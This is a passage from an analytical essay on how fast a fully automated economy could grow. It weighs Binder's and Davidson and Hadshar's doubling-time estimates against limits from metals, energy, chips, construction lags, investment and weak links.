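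The last row of the table is doubtful, however. Ten times today's copper would be 8 billion tonnes, of which 7.2 billion would have to come from new mining. Geologists think all deposits, including undiscovered ones, hold only 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Conventional mills also have difficulty processing ore that contains less than about 0.2 percent copper. Below about 0.1 percent, most of the copper is scattered through ordinary rock as individual atoms instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy that doubled every 14 months would grow tenfold in less than four years, so it would soon face this problem.

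A fully automated industry would therefore have to replace much of its copper, mostly with aluminium. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large with aluminium windings as with copper. Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so the main cost is the electricity to smelt it.

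Some rarer metals have no substitute that good. Dysprosium helps the magnets in powerful motors withstand heat, but it occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners might have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of metals that nobody needs to get one tonne of it. An automated industry could handle this extra processing, or it could use ferrite magnets, which are much weaker and would make motors bulkier.

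Oil would run short sooner than metals, because people burn most of it. The world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels and can probably recover another 1.5 trillion. Binder estimates that about 500 billion barrels went into building today's capital. Doubling that capital would take between 700 billion and 1 trillion barrels, including transport and other uses during the expansion, so the remaining oil would last for between one and two doublings. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times larger. Coal could support much more growth, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

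An economy could switch to electricity, but solar farms and nuclear plants need more capital than fossil-fuel plants for the same output. Binder models grids that each use a single power source, at costs projected for 2030. In emergency use, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 a year with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage would not last through the night, so a real solar grid would need more batteries, another power source or very long power lines. Cheaper panels and batteries would reduce the loss of growth.

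For the main estimate, growth of 0.59 a year or a doubling time of 14 months, Binder doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel, intending this to cover both poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels. His figures for electric grids imply a bigger slowdown. Combining them with his construction delays gives growth of about 0.40 a year with solar power and 0.44 with nuclear power, or doubling times of 21 and 19 months. In a later essay, Binder likewise says that doubling without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one. At least with present methods, 19 to 21 months is a better estimate than 14 for an industry that has to keep growing after the oil runs out.

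### Could chip production double every year?

A commenter on the first post in the series objected that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. Chip plants are very complex and their equipment takes a long time to make, so doubling production every year with current technology could be difficult. The commenter still thought a fairly fast industrial expansion was likely.

Binder replied that his calculation concerns how fast an economy could double once it had rearranged itself for growth, not how fast today's industries could expand. He argued that chip production in such an economy would take only a small share of all capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about its cost, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity in advance.

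A rough calculation supports him on lead times. Suppose materials for chip plants wait an average of two years before the plants open. An economy growing at 0.59 a year becomes 3.3 times as large in that time, so it has to devote about 3.3 times the share of its capacity to building chip plants that it would if they opened immediately. If chip plants would otherwise take 2 percent of investment, they now take 6 or 7 percent, which slows growth but doesn't stop it.

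This calculation assumes that twice as much equipment and labour produces twice as many working plants. The commenter doubted that much greater spending could expand such a complicated sector so smoothly, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling, if not the first. Four doublings would require 16 times as many chip plants and 16 times the output of lithography machines, ultra-pure chemicals and everything else those plants use.

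Binder's data are too coarse to settle the dispute. His input tables cover 398 sectors, but the American capital data cover only about 70 broader groups, so he gives each sector its group's average. Chip plants therefore get the average capital of all computer and electronics makers, many of which need much less equipment. Binder acknowledged in his reply that he might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. He could test this by giving chip plants their own capital costs and lead times.

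SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that customers are using all the capacity of N3, one of TSMC's most advanced processes. AI accounts for just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026, and SemiAnalysis expects 86 percent in 2027. Displacing phone and personal computer chips in this way would multiply AI's share by about 1.4, but taking the rest of N3 would multiply it by only another 1.16. Because some of the recent growth in AI chips came from taking capacity from other customers, it is a poor guide to how fast chip plants can multiply.

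*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* is more pessimistic. It suggests that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, expanding chip production would probably contribute no more than 1 percent of the growth in AI capabilities over the next decade. That argument starts from today's plants and suppliers, so it bears more on the early years of an expansion than on Binder's steady growth rate. But an economy would have to get through those years before it could reach the steady rate.

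A shortage might also affect only some kinds of chip. Much industrial equipment uses simpler chips, which factories can make without the most advanced lithography machines. If only advanced chips were scarce, an automated economy could keep building machines, but it would have to ration the computing that controls them.

### A simpler estimate

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar answer with much less data. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value had been new capital, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that highly capable AI management could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less. They also expect the benefit of running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of replacing human workers.

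Davidson and Hadshar also estimated the doubling time from the cost of a robot. If a robot costs $100,000 and does six times as much work as a labourer earning $40,000 a year, because it works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, it would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 includes only a fraction of the cost of the factory that made it, because factory owners spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double too, and each year's robots would have to cover the full cost of the new factories. Building the factories unusually fast would make them more expensive. Davidson and Hadshar think these costs would raise the doubling time to between one and two years, and that cheap AI labour might then halve it. They put less weight on this approach.

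The main text of their note puts the initial doubling time at around a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". The two-year figure from manufacturing data is better supported than the one-year figure, which depends on how much AI management would raise a factory's output, something nobody has measured. The manufacturing data also leave out the mines and power stations that factories depend on, whereas Binder includes them.

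Davidson and Hadshar mention that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. Those industries could draw materials, machines and workers from a much larger economy, whereas a self-sustaining industry would have to expand all its suppliers at the same pace. The agreement between the two estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of output to capital, and both calculations use data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

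## How long the change from today's economy would take

Even after machines could do all the work, an economy capable of doubling every 14 to 21 months would take time to reach that rate. Growth that fast needs large construction, machinery and metals industries, while the United States mostly produces consumer goods and services. On Binder's figures, machinery's share of American output would have to rise more than 15-fold. If total output stayed the same, machine makers would have to double their production about four times, which would itself require more machines.

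### People directed by AI

In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, people directed by AI would do much of the work. AI systems could advise each worker and use recordings from phones and other sensors to reorganise a whole factory. They could also coordinate thousands of people on a complicated project, changing the plan as problems came up. This requires no new machinery, so it could spread quickly if workers and regulators accepted such close monitoring.

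Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output could rise about tenfold, which they get by multiplying three factors:

- **More productive workers (2-fold).** In one study of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the mean, or roughly the best in 700, would produce 1.6 times the average. A similar study implies 1.9 times.
- **Better-run firms (3-fold).** Three papers on differences between firms imply that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average one.
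- **More manual workers (2-fold).** Office workers who lost their jobs to AI would move into physical work. Davidson and Hadshar cite no data for the size of this effect.

The product is 12, which they round to 10. With the lowest figures for workers and firms, and no office workers changing jobs, the product would be less than 3.

The factor for firms is the less secure of the two that rest on data. Some firms are more productive because they have newer equipment, which better management can't supply quickly. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by using two standard deviations instead of three. A reader objected that they might be underestimating the gain from better workers, because the best may be many times better than the average. Davidson and Hadshar cite one study in which workers three standard deviations above the median were 25 times as productive. But an assembly worker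 usually can't work much faster than the line moves, and advice through an earpiece doesn't provide strength or manual skill.

Materials and electricity are a bigger problem. Making ten times as many machines takes far more steel and power, however well people work. Good management can reduce waste and keep equipment running at night, but the expansion would still need more power stations. A tenfold rise within a few years is therefore more plausible for one industry, such as robot making, than for all physical production. The gain would also be one-off, since output would level off once everyone was working about as well as a person can. But even a threefold rise in machine tool output would be valuable, because machine tools are scarce at the start of an automated expansion.

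### A model with one automated sector

A simple model shows how long an automated sector would take to catch up with the rest of the economy. Investors put a fixed share of today's output into building it, and the sector reinvests everything it produces. In symbols,

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

- *K* is the automated sector's capital, which starts at zero.
- *g* is the rate at which that capital can reproduce itself.
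- *Y* is the yearly output of the old economy, which stays constant.
- *s* is the share of *Y* that investors put into the automated sector each year.

The solution is *K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1). If producing a dollar of output a year takes *k* dollars of capital, the automated sector matches the old economy when *K* = *kY*. Total output has then doubled. Substituting this into the solution gives the time it takes:

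*t* = ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) / *g*

For an example, take *g* = 0.6 a year and *k* = 2.5. The United States puts about 13 percent of its output into buildings, equipment and housing, which is a rough upper limit for *s* because most other production is of no use to the automated sector. The arithmetic gives these times:

| Share of output invested, *s* | Time for total output to double |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.2 years |
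| 5% | 5.7 years |
| 1% | 8.4 years |
| 0.1% | 12.2 years |

Cutting investment 130-fold, from 13 percent to 0.1 percent, only triples the time, because the automated sector builds most of its own capital. Even at 13 percent, outside investors supply only about a fifth of the capital the sector has when it catches up. Each tenfold cut in investment adds just under four years, the time the sector needs to grow tenfold by itself. The reproduction rate, *g*, matters more. If it were 0.3, doubling would take 6.4 years with 13 percent invested and 22 years with 0.1 percent.

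The value of *k* is a little too high for the automated sector because it comes from today's economy, where much of the capital is housing. A sector that needed that much capital per dollar of output could not grow by 60 percent a year from its own output. If the sector's yearly output is just enough to supply the capital for that growth, *gk* is 1 and the time in the first row falls to 3.6 years.

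The model's more serious fault is that it treats all investment as interchangeable. Investors with 13 percent of GDP to spend can't buy machine tools that haven't been made yet. They would compete with one another and with other buyers for machinery and builders, so Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first.

### Sector by sector

To include these shortages, Binder modelled 71 sectors of the American economy separately. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each sector's equipment to use and how much new equipment to build for it. No sector can produce more than its equipment allows. New equipment can be built only from the output left after the economy has supplied its own inputs, replaced worn-out capital and maintained today's consumption. The balance of imports and exports also stays the same.

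Whether the planner wants the most electricity or the most shoes in 20 years, the best plan is to shift the economy towards the mix of industries that grows fastest, let it grow, and switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by using the motorway even if it isn't on the direct route.

Machinery and metals double within months in this model. They are small industries, so a modest share of the economy's resources is enough to expand them quickly. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities, which supply electricity and gas, take longest. Utilities are already a large part of the economy, so there is less to divert to them from elsewhere, and power stations need a lot of capital. Since every other industry needs energy, the output of utilities is probably the best single measure of how large the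 economy has become. The model gives these times from the start of full automation:

| | Free labour, today's use of equipment | Robots and computing at cost, today's use | Robots and computing at cost, emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy output doubles | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Reaches 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Reaches 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

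The cost of robots and computing has little effect on how long the change takes. Running equipment around the clock shortens it considerably, because existing machines produce more while new ones are scarce. In the last column, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. The third is close to the 71-sector model's maximum rate of about one doubling a year, so by then the economy has nearly finished changing its mix of industries.

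These figures assume that new equipment starts working as soon as it is paid for. With a realistic average wait of about four to six months for buildings and equipment together, the first doubling in emergency use takes about four years instead of 2.4. Delays matter more during the change than later, because the planner needs the first new machines to make the next ones.

### Robots and old buildings

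A shortage of robots would not hold this expansion back for long. If equipment runs around the clock, the number of robots rises from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth. At $30,000 each, 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, a little over 1 percent of the value of buildings and equipment in the United States, which is roughly $50 trillion.

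The early part of this path broadly agrees with Denain and Rivière's work on robot supply, which Binder summarises as a plausible 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in 2030 after a surge in demand. Their estimate is based on factories and components, so it is a useful check on the model, which doesn't represent individual components. But the estimate is for the whole world and the model covers only the United States, which would need a large share of those robots, or a good supply of other kinds, to keep to the schedule.

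Converting existing capital saves little time in the model. Even if the planner can demolish capital in one sector and reuse an unrealistically high fraction of its components in another, energy output doubles only a few months sooner. The United States has more houses, shops and offices than a fast-growing industrial economy would need, but people are still using most of them, and spare housing is little help in building a power station. Letting people put off buying durable goods, such as cars and appliances, also makes a negligible difference.

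Conversion can still speed up robot production. Davidson and Hadshar expect companies to switch existing factories to making robots, which would let robot numbers grow quickly before anyone had to build new plants. But no industry has a large stock of idle generators, so conversion wouldn't do much to increase the energy supply.

### How much people would have to save

Holding consumption at today's level as output grew would require saving a very large share of that output. In emergency use without construction lags, investment passes 60 percent of output by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. People would be no poorer than before, but they would gain almost nothing from the enormous industrial boom.

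A second version of the model limits the share of output that the planner can invest. Everything else goes to people, whose consumption can never fall below today's level. With equipment running around the clock, energy output takes this long to double:

| Limit on investment | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% of output | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
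| 30% of output | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Investing more than about 70 percent brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Limiting investment to 50 percent lengthens the first doubling by only about two months, but the effect is larger later. With a half-year lag, the second doubling takes 1.9 years with no limit, 2.3 years with a 50 percent limit and 3.2 years with a 30 percent limit.

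With a half-year lag and a 50 percent limit, which seem reasonable middle values, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. Growth over that period averages about 17 percent a year, far above anything a large economy has sustained but well short of doubling annually. During the second doubling, growth averages about 35 percent a year.

Consumption could also rise during the change, but only after roughly a year. Several industries sell all their spare output to consumers, so they would need that time to add capacity before they could serve more customers.

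Binder estimates that if an economy reinvested half its output, its output and consumption would both eventually double every 20 months. This looks slightly optimistic beside his other results. Halving his main growth rate of 0.59 a year gives a doubling time of 28 months, or perhaps 26, since construction delays reduce growth less when growth is slower. The 20-month figure is closer to the doubling time at half the growth rate he found before including those delays and the rising cost of mining and fuel.

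Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year for the first robot doublings also assumes that all output goes back into production. About 20 percent does today, and a reply in the comments on their post acknowledges that doublings would take five times as long if that share stayed the same. The result is similar in the 71-sector model, where energy production takes just under six years to double for the first time if people consume 80 percent of output, even in emergency use with no construction lag.

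Countries in an arms race might save far more than this, and people who expected to be much richer soon might save less. The model can't predict how much they would save, because that depends on what people and governments want. Even if people consumed a large share of output, abundance would still take some time. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new products that people would want once they became cheap.

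### What the model leaves out

The model's timeline starts when machines can do every job, and it assumes that they are ready to do it everywhere. In practice, adapting robots to each mine, foundry and power station would take time. General-purpose robots would shorten this work, and one site's solutions would often help at the next, but old plants differ in many small ways. Early construction would probably be slower too, while robot crews learned to build. If the average lag during this period were a year instead of half a year, the first doubling would take about a year and a half longer.

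Investors might also hesitate. Two years of hesitation would add nearly half to a change that otherwise took 4.3 years, which would matter to a government working out how long it would have to respond once AI could do all human work. Binder argues that a few years' delay in adoption matters little when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that is right for predicting the date of the change.

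The planner also has exact information about what every industry will need, which no real investor has, so it starts building power stations for factories that don't exist yet. A real electricity company would want customers before it built a power station, but those customers would want electricity before they built their factories. Long-term contracts and government guarantees can solve this problem, and high prices would show where the shortages were, but companies would still build too much of some things and too little of others. The model's times are therefore closer to the fastest possible schedule than to a central forecast, at least for an economy that starts with the industries of 2017.

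The change could be faster if it began from an economy that had already started to adapt. Machines will be able to do many jobs before they can do every job, and companies will probably have expanded their output of robots, chips and electricity by then. Workers directed by AI could add to the stock of machine tools in the same years. China makes more than half of the world's steel and has a much larger machinery industry than the United States, so it would probably begin closer to the mix of industries that grows fastest. The model doesn't allow imports, but the United States could buy some of the machines it lacked from abroad. It would then depend on foreign suppliers during the years when machines were scarcest.

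## How much better technology could raise the growth rate

The growth rates given so far assume that factories keep using the American methods of 2017, with machines doing the workers' jobs. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive, interest rates were low and people had to be in the building. Companies in a fully automated economy would have reasons to choose differently, and Binder expects this to make growth considerably faster. His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months, compared with about once a year under the old methods. The estimate relies only on techniques that companies use now or have used before.

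### Known methods, chosen for cheap labour

Binder first removes everything that companies need only because they employ people, such as staff lunches and payroll departments. He cuts offices entirely and takes 10 percent off the cost of vehicles and factory buildings, because they would no longer need cabs, toilets, locker rooms or parking. Combined with the fastest building times he considers realistic, this gives growth of 0.88 a year, or a doubling every nine and a half months. He trusts this step most, although he says his estimate of how much legal and accounting work would disappear is crude.

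Better management could bring every plant closer to the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces roughly 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, because the rest reflects prices, location and measurement error. This would raise growth only modestly, partly because some of the better plants' advantage comes from saving labour, which would already be cheap.

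Companies could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wears out, so for most of its life the machine will add a negligible share of output. The savings have limits, since a foundation, for example, has to carry the same load however long it is used. Binder considers a 10 percent cut in capital costs conservative, but he is unsure about larger cuts because the limits he uses for each type of equipment are Claude's guesses, not based on measurements.

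Finally, each industry could use more labour and fewer machines. By Binder's figures, robots and computing would do a person's job for about 8 percent of today's wage. Economists have measured how companies respond to small changes in wages, but not to a 92 percent fall, so he warns against taking this result too seriously. Together, all four changes give a growth rate of about 1.3 to 1.4 a year, or a doubling roughly every six months.

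### Why a 1947 steel mill could beat a modern one

Another way to estimate the effect of cheap labour is to look at older economic data, because companies used to employ more people and less machinery. Binder used American input-output tables going back to 1947 to calculate the maximum growth rate if labour were free, and found that this rate has more than halved since then. Over those decades, manufacturers raised output per worker by replacing workers with machines, but an economy that builds its own workers grows faster when each dollar of output requires less equipment.

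Binder compares an old steel mill that employs 50 people with a modern one that employs five but needs far more machinery. Suppose the old mill has $10 million of equipment, the modern one has $20 million, and both make the same amount of steel. Ignoring materials and wear, their yearly costs would be:

| | Old mill | Modern mill |
|---|---|---|
| Today, with wages of $70,000 and a 5% return on equipment | $4.0 million | $1.4 million |
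| After automation, with labour at 8% of that wage and a 70% return | $7.3 million | $14.0 million |

The required return is so high after automation because the same resources could otherwise go into an economy that doubles every year. Equipment then accounts for nearly all the cost, and the old mill is cheaper.

Binder had a program choose the cheapest way to make each product, using methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Each method uses inputs from its own year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also uses builders and lawyers from 1972. The exceptions are robots and computing, which always come from 2017. The program mostly chose the oldest methods for heavy industry and 1987 methods for machinery.

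Only 97 of the 398 sectors can be compared across the years. Binder gets growth of 1.12 a year, or a doubling every seven and a half months, when he removes the costs of human presence and uses only the products he could compare in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. Adding the other products, better management and cheaper equipment raises growth to between 1.7 and 1.8 a year, or a doubling in under five months. The slow end of his four-to-eight-month range is much better supported than the fast end, which relies on inflation-adjusted prices and the guesses about durability. Even the physical comparisons may miss some differences in quality, since a tonne of 1947 steel might not suit a modern machine.

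Countries that use more labour today might also have an advantage. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder says he expects Chinese production methods to allow somewhat faster growth for this reason, though he could not find reliable Chinese data.

The whole range assumes that factories run around the clock and that all output goes back into production. Binder has also not recalculated the rising cost of mining for this new mix of methods.

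### When waiting matters more than efficiency

Construction lags cost more at these higher speeds. If an industry would grow at rate *a* without delays, the balance from the earlier one-industry example gives its growth rate, *g*, with a lag of *L* years:

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

With *a* at 0.8 and a lag of half a year, *g* is about 0.59. Other values give:

| Growth without a lag, *a* | Half-year lag | Quarter-year lag |
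|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 1.6 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 2.40 | 3.41 |
| 16 | 3.21 | 4.81 |

With an equipment efficiency of 0.8 and a half-year lag, doubling the efficiency raises growth by 65 percent, while halving the lag raises it by only 14 percent. If efficiency starts at 8 with the same lag, doubling it adds 34 percent and halving the lag adds 42 percent. A very fast-growing economy would therefore gain more from quicker construction than from more productive machines. There would still be a limit to how quick construction could get, because concrete needs time to harden and furnace linings need time to cure.

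### Energy payback

An energy source's payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. The growth rate of an economy that runs on such panels cannot exceed 1 divided by the payback time, even if everything else is free. In this example the limit is 0.1 a day, or a doubling about every seven days. (It is less than ten because the first new panels start helping to make others before the ten days are over.)

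A reader of Davidson and Hadshar objected that the time solar panels take to generate the energy used to make them would prevent the very fast doublings the two consider possible. Binder's figures show that this does limit growth with today's technology. If solar panels supplied an all-electric American economy, the power sector would take 1.6 years to produce the electricity needed to replace itself, so the economy could not double in less than 13 months.

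The corresponding payback times today are about 30 days for power stations and 41 days for oil and gas extraction. Each figure counts only the sector's own output that it needs, so the power station figure excludes fuel that other industries burn directly to make the steel and concrete. Binder reports that studies counting all the energy used in construction find payback times of around a year for today's energy sources.

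For the whole economy, excluding offices and other human costs, switching from today's energy mix to solar power would lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to 17. Neither figure includes construction lags. Binder's range of four to eight months therefore applies to an economy that still burns fossil fuels, unless solar power becomes much quicker to reproduce.

He thinks it could. Most of a solar panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors, so he designed a system to last one year. Its panels are plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and contain two thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light. Robots would unroll the films and staple them to the ground. Batteries would store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it at night as the iron rusted. With these batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would take about ten days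 to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

The factories that make the system also take energy to build. In a slow economy, that energy is spread over decades of production, but if the economy doubles every few weeks, most factories are only a few weeks old. Including the factories and their construction time raises the shortest possible doubling time to 16 days. If factories were as capital-intensive as today's, it would be about 32 days even before counting delays.

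The savings come mainly from using less material. Making each material more efficiently would help less, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy. Nuclear power could in principle have a similarly short payback time, but large plants take too long to build.

Binder developed his design with help from Claude, and it is still far from a working product. Nobody makes such perovskite panels at commercial scale, and researchers have tested a key battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply, though seawater contains more iodine and a different panel might not need caesium.

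In Binder's model, free energy raises the whole economy's growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from 7 months to about five and a half. Steel and machine tools then limit growth. He thinks mining and smelting could keep up with faster energy production, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains.

### Learning from production

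Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Under Wright's law, the cost per unit falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If the cost per unit halves every *N* doublings, it is proportional to the total number made raised to the power −1/*N*.

Davidson and Hadshar use this law to project how an industrial explosion would speed up. If robots and other machines cost half as much to make, the same machines can produce twice as many new ones, and the growth rate doubles. They found no trustworthy data for robots, so they looked at other sectors. Production had to double about three times to halve costs in the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 times in hardware industries and 2 to 10 times in energy. They put the number for computer chips at 0.2, which one reader thought should be about 2. They conclude that robot numbers would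 probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled.

With three doublings per halving of cost, each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. As in the software loop, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, here less than five years, so some limit must stop the acceleration.

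Davidson and Hadshar suggest that sunlight might limit how far growth can go. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each, a billion times as many as companies had built by 2025. That increase takes 30 doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and costs halve every five doublings, the doubling time falls to about six days by the end. If costs halve every three doublings, it falls to nine hours. If they halve with every doubling, it falls to three hundredths of a second, which is far too short for any machine that has to move material.

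The curve therefore has to flatten at some point, and it could flatten early. Some costs have a minimum, such as the energy needed to turn ore into metal. If a tenth of a machine's cost can never fall, learning can make growth at most ten times faster.

The projection also depends on what counts as experience. Davidson and Hadshar start from fewer than 100,000 humanoids, but Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 50 million robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners and drones. If making the motors and batteries for those robots provides useful experience, only about 21 doublings remain before the sunlight limit, and the doubling time would fall to about three days instead of nine hours.

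Factories and steel mills are a bigger problem. People have already built so many that doubling the total takes far longer than doubling the number of humanoid robots, so robots could become much cheaper while the cost of factories and mills barely falls. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of equipment with a poor learning curve could hold back everything else.

Fast doublings also leave less time to learn. Engineers had years to study each generation of solar panels, but a 231-day test of a robot's wiring would take longer than a four-month doubling. Superintelligent AI might learn more from each doubling than people do, as another reader suggested, and simulations could replace some tests. The first few reductions in doubling time are therefore plausible, but past learning curves are poor evidence for doublings in days or hours.

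### Very small and biological machines

Small machines can reproduce faster than large ones. A cutting tool moving at the same speed crosses a part a fifth as long in a fifth of the time. The rate at which machines can process material is roughly proportional to the square of their length, while their mass is proportional to the cube, so machines a fifth as long could process their own mass about five times as fast. One engineer estimated that a miniature machine shop on this scale could double in about five weeks, and later generations could build full-sized machines. Some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, doesn't improve in this way.

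Living things reproduce faster still. Rutgers University calls duckweed the world's fastest-growing plant, and Davidson and Hadshar note that some bacteria double in hours. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think the shortest possible doubling time for machines complex enough to rebuild a modern economy is probably days or weeks. A reader replied that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design, so a superintelligent AI might do better.

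These examples show that self-reproduction does not have to take a year. Duckweed and algae are the most relevant because they grow from sunlight, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, whereas fruit flies and rats depend on food made by other organisms, like a factory that imports most of its parts. But algae can't supply electricity, form large rigid structures or send energy over long distances. Their growth gives engineers no method for building a machine that does all this and also reproduces in hours.

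Nanotechnology might avoid some of these limits, but if its machines had to store power overnight and send it across a country, they would still need batteries and cables. In that case, Binder expects doubling times of weeks. If the machines could do everything locally, he can't rule out energy production that doubles in several days.

Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar think biological machines or nanotechnology could arrive before large numbers of ordinary robots. One proposed breeding small organisms that multiply as fast as fruit flies, then merge and metamorphose into large animals that can work. The animals could build ordinary mines and factories without waiting for a supply of motors and precision gears. Critics replied that designing such organisms would require a superhuman understanding of biology.

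If AI systems had that understanding, they might need only a laboratory to start, and they could test many fast-growing organisms in the time it takes to build one factory. However, the proposal includes no estimate of how hard it would be to design such organisms, and the existence of fruit flies doesn't help us estimate the difficulty.

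## What could slow or stop automated growth

The doubling times so far assume that machines can do every job in the supply chain and that people let them. Many economists expect that a few jobs machines can't do will hold back everything else. Governments, voters and AI companies could also decide they don't want growth that fast.

### Weak links in past growth

Economists call a task a weak link if production depends on it and more of something else can't make up for it. A car factory that makes engines a thousand times faster won't sell more cars if it can't get more tyres. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that someone with a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but isn't 100 million times more productive.

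Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how much weak links have mattered. They studied total factor productivity, the part of growth that more workers and more equipment don't explain. In American private business it rose by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. In their model, a company gives a task to machines once they become cheaper than people. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. This gives a simple formula:

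productivity growth = *b* + *s* × *d*

- *b* is growth from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources, at most −0.1 percent a year.
- *s* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, on average 0.35.
- *d* is how much faster machines improve than people, at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if companies had automated no further tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept improving at their old tasks, but those tasks would have become so cheap that *s* would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 0.42. Productivity growth would have been 87 percent lower, a loss of about one of its 1.2 percentage points.

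That figure is much less certain than it looks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when machines took over each task, and it put the automated share of tasks in private business at a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The result also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The loss is 87 percent when σ is 0.3, 57 percent when σ is 0.1, and 134 percent when σ is 0.5, the value Jones and Tonetti preferred in an earlier version. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum value of *d* falls to 0.1 points, and the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered much.

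### What weak links imply for AI

Suppose AI became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *c* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by (1 / (1 − *c*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), which gives these increases:

| Tasks automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of costs) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

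Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation produces new ideas, and the ideas make further automation possible. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If every industry instead automates as fast as computer manufacturing has, growth reaches 6.1 percent a year in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In that case, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

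Whether growth explodes in this model depends on a measure of feedback, as it does in models of AI research. With σ at 0.3, the measure is roughly (0.5 + 1.43*x*) / 3, where *x* is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if the measure is above 1, which requires an *x* above 1.75. In the historical pattern, *x* is 1.7. ChatGPT's estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.7 from 1.75, so the model can't show that weak links prevent an explosion. The finding that growth would accelerate slowly is more robust, at least if automation starts at roughly its past pace.

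The disagreement between economists and AI optimists about growth seems to depend at least as much on the speed of automation as on weak links, as a reply from Binder helps to show. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. But *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because its author expects automation to come sooner than Jones will consider.

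### If people must do one task in twenty

Binder accepts that machines might be unable to do some tasks, but points out that workers replaced by machines elsewhere could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That growth would take 4.3 doublings, which is about five years if output doubles every 14 months, or seven and a half years if it doubles every 21 months. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

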